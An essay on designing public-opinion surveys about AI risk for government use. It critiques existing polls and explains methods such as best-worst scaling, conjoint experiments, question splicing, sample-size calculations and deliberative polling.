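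Scepticism is more justified when someone uses the same polls to defend a particular law. Most respondents have never had to choose between safety rules and something they value, and the SB 1047 polls show how many will change sides when a question mentions jobs. Deliberative surveys, which give people information and time before they answer, are one attempt to deal with this. Even opposition to data centres may not be nationwide. Mamo, who had heard a lot of anger during the campaign, thought a national ban on building them would be a mistake because some areas want the economic development.

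Public worry is even weaker evidence of how dangerous AI is. People's estimates of the chance of extinction differed by a factor of 600,000 when researchers changed the answer format and added examples, so a minister can't use them to judge the size of the risk. A majority can still be right that a technology needs monitoring, even if they can't usefully estimate the odds.

But the low priority the public gives AI is an equally poor reason for governments to do nothing. Americans also ranked infectious disease low among possible dangers shortly before Covid-19. Lakshya Jain of The Argument compared AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion was unpopular, but they didn't reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended that right in 2022. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs feared that AI would matter as much to voters only after a crisis,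 when a government would be writing its rules in a hurry.

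## What would a survey need in order to guide governance decisions?

To guide a decision, a survey has to cover the choice the government faces, including what people would give up under each option. Researchers also have to repeat the same questions on fixed dates, with a sample large enough to detect a change. No existing series on AI risk meets all of these requirements. Pew's comes closest on dates and sampling, but its finding that 52% of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI doesn't show how much risk they would accept, which harm they would tackle first or how long they would wait for a safer technology.

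### Matching the question to the decision

| Decision | What the government needs to know | Type of question |
|---|---|---|
| Setting an acceptable level of risk | The largest risk people would accept for a given benefit | A choice between stated risks and benefits, with numbers that vary at random |
| Choosing which harms to regulate first | How people rank harms against each other | Repeated choices of the most and least urgent harm from short lists |
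| Judging consent to a slowdown | How quickly support falls as the cost rises | Support for a specific measure, with a cost that varies at random |

Researchers often have people rate each harm separately to find out which ones matter most. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), voters and AI experts used sliders to rate the likelihood and impact of 18 risks. The likelihood slider for extinction started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%, so someone who put the chance at 0.1% had to answer either 0% or 1%, which is ten times their estimate. Even accurate ratings wouldn't show what people want done first, because people may think the government can do little about the worst harm.

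A better method for setting priorities is best–worst scaling, in which people see several short lists and pick the most and least urgent harm from each. Each harm then gets a score between −1 and 1:

score = (times chosen as most urgent − times chosen as least urgent) / times shown

Suppose 1,000 people each see six lists of four harms, drawn evenly from a set of twelve, and pick the most and least urgent harm in each list. Each harm appears 2,000 times. If people choose job losses as most urgent 700 times and as least urgent 200 times, its score is (700 − 200) / 2,000, or 0.25. The scores depend on which twelve harms the researchers include, so the set has to stay the same from one survey to the next. Pew's open-ended answers would be a good source of harms to include, since the worry people mentioned most, the erosion of human abilities and connections, is one experts might leave out.

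Survey questions about slowing AI development usually don't mention the downsides of doing so. *Implications for Governance* offered four options, from accelerating AI progress to pausing it indefinitely, without stating the downsides of any of them. The 2023 American survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) also measured support for slowing or banning AI without mentioning any downsides.

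Environmental economists have a standard way of measuring how much people would give up for something. They present each person with one randomly chosen price and see how support falls as the price rises. A survey about AI could vary the delay in new medicines instead of a price. If 70% supported a slowdown that delayed medicines by one year, 55% supported it at five years and 45% at ten, support would fall below half at about seven and a half years. A government considering a two-year pause would learn much more from these results than from a single figure for support.

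Real policies combine several features, and a conjoint experiment can measure how much each one matters. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes one in which people compared two proposed regulations, chose one, and said how much they supported each. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal aimed to protect people from AI harms or to promote innovation, and whether it applied nationally or internationally. Because these features varied independently, the effect of a safety aim is how much more often people chose proposals with that aim than proposals meant to promote innovation.

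This kind of experiment would be more useful if the proposals specified the length of the delay and the size of the risk. Suppose a ten-year delay makes people choose a proposal 12 percentage points less often, while cutting the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 1% makes them choose it 20 points more often. On average, respondents would then accept the delay in exchange for the lower risk. But a minority who would lose their jobs might strongly oppose the proposal, and the average wouldn't show this, so researchers should also report the results by occupation and income.

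### Surveys of acceptable risk

Governments have discussed thresholds that would trigger extra safety checks on advanced AI, but Schuett, Choi and colleagues noted in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) that it was still unclear which would be appropriate. AI companies set their own thresholds and don't necessarily consult the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for how it had defined its risk tolerance, because no evidence showed that the developer had asked the public what risk was acceptable or had justified departing from other industries' norms.

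The most direct attempt to ask the public is an Australian survey of 933 people, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports these results:

- 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80% would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay.
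- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

The answers about delay are the most useful for policy because people had to weigh a gain in safety against a wait. Support was lower for the longer delay, which suggests that people considered its length.

The aviation result is harder to use because few people know that the chance of dying on a commercial flight is about 1 in 30 million, and respondents give up nothing by agreeing that AI should be as safe as flying. If everyone who didn't refuse the 1% risk of catastrophe was willing to accept it, at least 44% of respondents wanted AI to be as safe as flying but would also accept a risk 300,000 times that of dying on a flight.

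Noetel's claim that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public expects relies on the aviation answer and appears to compare deaths per year. Noetel pictures five Dreamliners crashing every day. At 300 people per plane, that would kill about 550,000 people a year, or 3,700 times the 150 or so who die in commercial flying. But the forecasts behind the comparison give a 2% to 12% chance of a catastrophe by 2100, not a steady number of deaths. People may not see a small chance of an enormous disaster as equivalent to daily plane crashes, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. Some would consider it much worse because society could never recover.

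A stronger version of the survey would randomly vary the risk people are asked to accept, for example from 0.01% to 10%. If about the same share accepted 0.1% and 10%, people would be reacting to the idea of a risk rather than its size, and a regulator shouldn't use the answers to set a threshold. The survey would also show some people the risk as odds, because changes in number format have greatly shifted the public's estimates of extinction risk.

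Acceptable risk may be easier to measure for a specific use of AI. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) gave people a scenario in which generative AI helps resolve legal conflicts. On average, participants rated the severity of the risks at 3.0 out of 5 and their magnitude, or how widely they would be felt, at 3.6. The researchers then measured whether participants would accept those risks and asked them to explain the trade-off in their own words. A regulator can act on such explanations, for instance by requiring a human lawyer to check the result if participants say that would make the risk acceptable.

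### A core of questions that never change

A government survey should start with about six questions and never alter them. Two could be Pew's question on concern and excitement about AI and YouGov's on AI ending the human race, which both have several years of results. The rest would cover how likely people think a catastrophe is by a fixed date, how they rank the harms, how much risk they would accept, and whether they would support a slowdown that had drawbacks.

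The core questions should come first in every survey. Questions on new subjects, such as rogue agents, can follow in a section that changes each time, where they won't influence answers to the core questions. Monmouth University put questions on new subjects first in 2023, which is one reason the 11-point rise it found is hard to interpret.

The questions also have to be clear to people who rarely think about AI. Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours that Pew avoids terms such as "algorithmic bias", and that even "recognises patterns in data" could confuse a retired relative who hasn't used a computer at work for a decade. Pew often offers "not sure" as an answer, and on some questions about a fifth of people choose it. Governments should want to know how many people are undecided, because if 60% support a policy, opinion is more settled when 5% are undecided than when 25% are.

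A survey should draw all its respondents from one probability sample frame, because false answers in opt-in panels can distort results, especially for young people. Adding questions to an existing survey is cheaper than running a new one. Dreksler and colleagues suggest the European Social Survey and the International Social Survey Programme, which already have the necessary samples and staff, but such surveys are infrequent and have little room for new questions.

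Pollsters should set interview dates years ahead, perhaps every March and September, so that alarming news doesn't determine when people are asked. They can still run an extra survey after a major event, but should report it separately from the main series. They could also measure opinion continuously. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes an automated daily survey on whether people support further development of AI. With 100 interviews a day, researchers could compare the 1,500 people interviewed in the 15 days before an unexpected event with the 1,500 interviewed in the 15 days after.

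That survey also included a question on how willing people are to take risks in general, from 0 to 10. People who were more willing to take risks were more supportive of AI. Such a question would help a government tell whether people are cautious about AI in particular or about everything.

Finally, pollsters should publish the full questionnaire in its original order, the weights and the anonymised answers. When researchers first compiled the AI SHARE database, only 17% of publications provided raw data and 16% provided a codebook, which explains what each recorded answer means. With individual answers from the Australian survey, anyone could count the people who wanted aviation-level safety but accepted a 1% risk, instead of just calculating the minimum possible number.

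### Joining an old question to a new one

Sometimes a question has to change, for example because a word has gone out of use. The pollster can continue the series by splicing, which starts with a split-ballot experiment comparing the old wording with the new one. The difference between the two results is the effect of the new wording, which the pollster can subtract from later results.

| Year | Old wording | New wording | Series in terms of the old wording |
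|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40% | – | 40% |
| 2026 | 45% | 51% | 45% |
| 2027 | – | 54% | 54% − 6 = 48% |

In this invented example, someone who compared the published figures of 45% and 54% would report a 9-point rise in one year, but 6 of those points come from the new wording and 3 from a change in opinion. Pew could have separated the two effects in the same way when it changed its question after 2021, as could Chapman University when it replaced "computers" with "AI".

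Splicing makes comparisons between surveys with different wordings less precise, because the wording effect is itself an estimate. Suppose each survey has 3,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, and 1,500 people get each wording in 2026. The margin of error on the wording effect is 4.4 points. The 8-point rise from 2023 to 2027 has a margin of error of 5.4 points, compared with 3.1 if the wording had never changed. Running the overlap in two surveys instead of one would reduce the margin on the rise from 5.4 to 4.4 points.

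The effect of a new wording can also shrink as opinion approaches 0% or 100%, where answers have less room to move. A common solution is to assume that the wording multiplies the odds instead of adding a fixed number of points. If the old wording produces 45% and the new one 51%, the odds rise from 0.82 (0.45 / 0.55) to 1.04, a factor of 1.27. At 80% under the old wording, the same factor would give about 84% under the new one, an effect of 4 points rather than 6. Repeating the overlap every few years would show whether either assumption holds.

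### How many people to interview

The sample size depends on the smallest change that would alter the decision. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that if opinion really changes by that amount, the survey has an 80% chance of detecting it. For two separate samples, with shares p₁ and p₂:

people per survey = design effect × (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 is the usual threshold for ruling out chance, and the 0.84 gives the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 50% to 53% with a design effect of 1.5 takes 1.5 × 7.85 × 0.4991 / 0.0009, or about 6,500 people per survey.

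| Change from 50% | New people each time | Same people both times |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 14,700 | 4,400 |
| 3 points | 6,500 | 1,960 |
| 5 points | 2,350 | 700 |
| 10 points | 580 | 170 |

A sample of about 3,200 people is just large enough for a 3-point change to exceed the margin of error. But it would detect a true 3-point change only half the time, because chance is as likely to push the measured change below the margin of error as above it.

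Most AI polls are too small to reliably detect changes of 3 to 5 points. YouGov's April 2026 survey on extinction had about 1,100 respondents and a design effect of 1.65. Comparing two polls like that gives a 45% chance of detecting a 5-point change and about a 20% chance of detecting a 3-point change, so opinion may have moved by several points even when they show no significant change. With two surveys like Pew's from June 2025, which had 5,023 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, the chance of detecting a 3-point change rises to about 75%.

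Detecting a change within a subgroup takes as many respondents from that subgroup as detecting the same change in the whole public takes overall. Adults under 30 are about a fifth of the population, and detecting a 5-point change among them takes 2,350 of them in each survey. A sample with the normal age mix would need almost 12,000 people to include that many, so it would be cheaper to interview extra young people and give each of them less weight in the national figure.

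The last column of the table shows how much smaller a sample can be if a panel re-interviews the same people. With an assumed correlation of 0.7 between a person's answers at the two dates, a panel needs 70% fewer respondents. A panel can also reveal changes that cancel out. If a tenth of the public becomes worried and another tenth stops worrying, the total number of worried people stays the same, but a government would want to know that a fifth of the public had changed their minds.

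If 15% of panel members drop out between surveys, only about half are left by the fifth, and those who stay may be unusually interested in AI. Being asked about AI twice a year may also make people pay more attention to it. Replacing a third of the panel each time would limit both problems and let researchers compare new members' answers with those of returning members.

### Pooling the polls that already exist

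A government that can't wait for a new series could try to combine existing polls in a statistical model. The model treats each published result as a sum:

poll result = true opinion at that date + wording effect + house effect + noise

A poll result combines public opinion, the polling firm's house effect, the effect of the question's wording, and noise from sampling error. With enough overlapping polls, a computer can estimate the first three. Suppose firm A finds 45% in January and 47% when it repeats the question in June. Firm B asks the same question in June and finds 51%, so its house effect relative to A is 4 points. In September, firm B asks a differently worded question and finds 63%. Subtracting the house effect leaves 59%, but nobody can tell how much of the 12-point increase since June is opinion and how much is wording, because neither firm asked both versions at the same time.

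One more poll would solve this. If firm B had also asked its new question in June and found 61%, the wording effect would be 10 points, and September's 63% would mean opinion stood at 49%, a rise of 2 points. This calculation ignores sampling error, which a real model would also have to estimate.

The model fails when every pollster uses its own wording once, because each new poll adds a new unknown. Ten such polls provide ten results, but the model must estimate ten wording effects in addition to opinion and house effects. Some set of wording effects would therefore fit the data perfectly whether public opinion had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

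Statisticians can get around this by assuming that wording effects vary randomly around zero, but the resulting estimates are too imprecise to be useful. Suppose the effects have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is modest given that US poll results on AI and extinction have ranged from 16% to 77% since 2025. With five differently worded polls a year, the margin of error on a change between two years is about 19 points, however many people each pollster interviews. The estimate is also biased if wording changes in a consistent direction, for example as pollsters increasingly ask about "threats".

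Ready Research's collection shows that there is little to pool. Its three groups of questions on extinction or catastrophe contain 21 questions in total, and each group covers only three points in time. The largest group has 13 questions spread over ten countries. Election forecasters can pool polls successfully because nearly all pollsters ask whom people will vote for, and the election then shows how far off each firm was. Surveys about fear of AI can't be checked this way because there will never be an equivalent count of how many people fear it.

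Pooling is more realistic for general concern, because Pew, Gallup and YouGov have each repeated a question about it. Each firm asks a different question, so a model can't separate the effect of the firm from the effect of its wording. It can still estimate a common trend if the questions measure the same attitude, but they may not, since Gallup's results fell between 2023 and 2025 while Pew's barely moved.

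### Informing people before asking them

Most people have never considered how much AI risk they would accept, so some researchers give them information and time to think about it. In a deliberative poll, a sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers both times without the briefing or discussions. If support for a policy rises 12 points among the participants and 3 points in the control group, deliberation accounts for 9 points of the participants' increase.

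Several such exercises have dealt with AI. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one that Stanford University ran for Meta, the owner of Facebook, in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States in 2023. Most participants supported letting chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, provided that users are told. Deliberation is good at producing conditions like this, which a standard yes-or-no question on privacy would have missed.

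For *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, by the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about consumers. This is closer to what a legislator needs, since the participants considered proposals from an actual law. But the samples are so small that, even without a design effect, the margin of error is 6.9 points for the national group and 13.6 points for Colorado. Samples of this size could reveal a large change in opinion, but not which side of a close question has the majority.

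The organisers' choice of subject matters as much as the sample. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, whose partners included Microsoft and PayPal, brought together 503 people in India and the United States to discuss how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Participants could recommend limits on agents, but the agenda presupposed that companies would build them. A government deciding whether to slow development would have to ask participants about that option.

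The main objection to deliberative surveys is that participants stop being representative once they have been informed. A poll of people who have spent a weekend studying AI doesn't measure the views of voters who haven't read the briefing, and those voters will judge the government at the next election. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who refuse, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the outcome. Estimates of the risk rose by 6 points in about an hour in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed.

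This is a good reason not to present informed opinion as public opinion, but a weaker reason not to collect it. An ordinary survey better predicts how voters would react to a new law tomorrow, while a deliberative one may show whether they would still support it after learning what it does. If 80% support a slowdown before deliberation and 75% still do after hearing its drawbacks, a government can be fairly confident in that support. If the figure drops to 40%, the original 80% did not measure consent to the actual policy. This comparison needs the control group and a follow-up some months later, because people may return to their earlier views.

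Cheaper formats reach more people but represent them less well. The Collective Intelligence Project had 1,103 people in 69 countries answer questions and vote on each other's ideas, and 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than elected representatives. The organisers describe this as a structured dialogue, not a nationally representative poll. An average of 16 participants per country is too few to measure any country's opinion, but researchers could use the responses to find questions for a proper survey.

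### What climate surveys can teach

Research on climate opinion shows the value of asking the same question regularly. Since November 2008, Yale University and George Mason University have asked Americans whether global warming is happening, usually twice a year, using the same description of global warming each time and a randomly recruited panel. The share who thought so fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in January 2010, then returned to 70% by September 2012, a drop and recovery that the first and last of those surveys alone would have missed.

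The researchers also kept the term "global warming" when many others switched to "climate change". In 2014 they tested the two terms on random groups and found that "global warming" produced stronger reactions, so switching would have made concern appear to fall even if it hadn't. Because they have asked so many people the same questions, they can combine the surveys to estimate opinion in individual states and counties. A government could use similar estimates for AI to see where people would accept a data centre.

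Public opinion on AI will be harder to track than opinion on global warming, because the products people think of as AI have changed greatly since 2008, while "global warming" still means much the same thing. A survey could deal with this by asking a small part of each sample what came to mind when they read "AI". If the answers shift from chatbots to robots or autonomous agents, researchers can still compare worry over time among people who pictured the same kind of AI.

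Climate researchers have also asked about personal sacrifice. In a survey of 125 countries published in 2024, Andre and colleagues found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income every month to fight global warming, but that people thought only 43% of others in their country would. Dreksler and colleagues recommend similar work on AI. A government would learn from it whether people are willing to pay for safety, and whether they are keeping quiet because they wrongly believe few others would.
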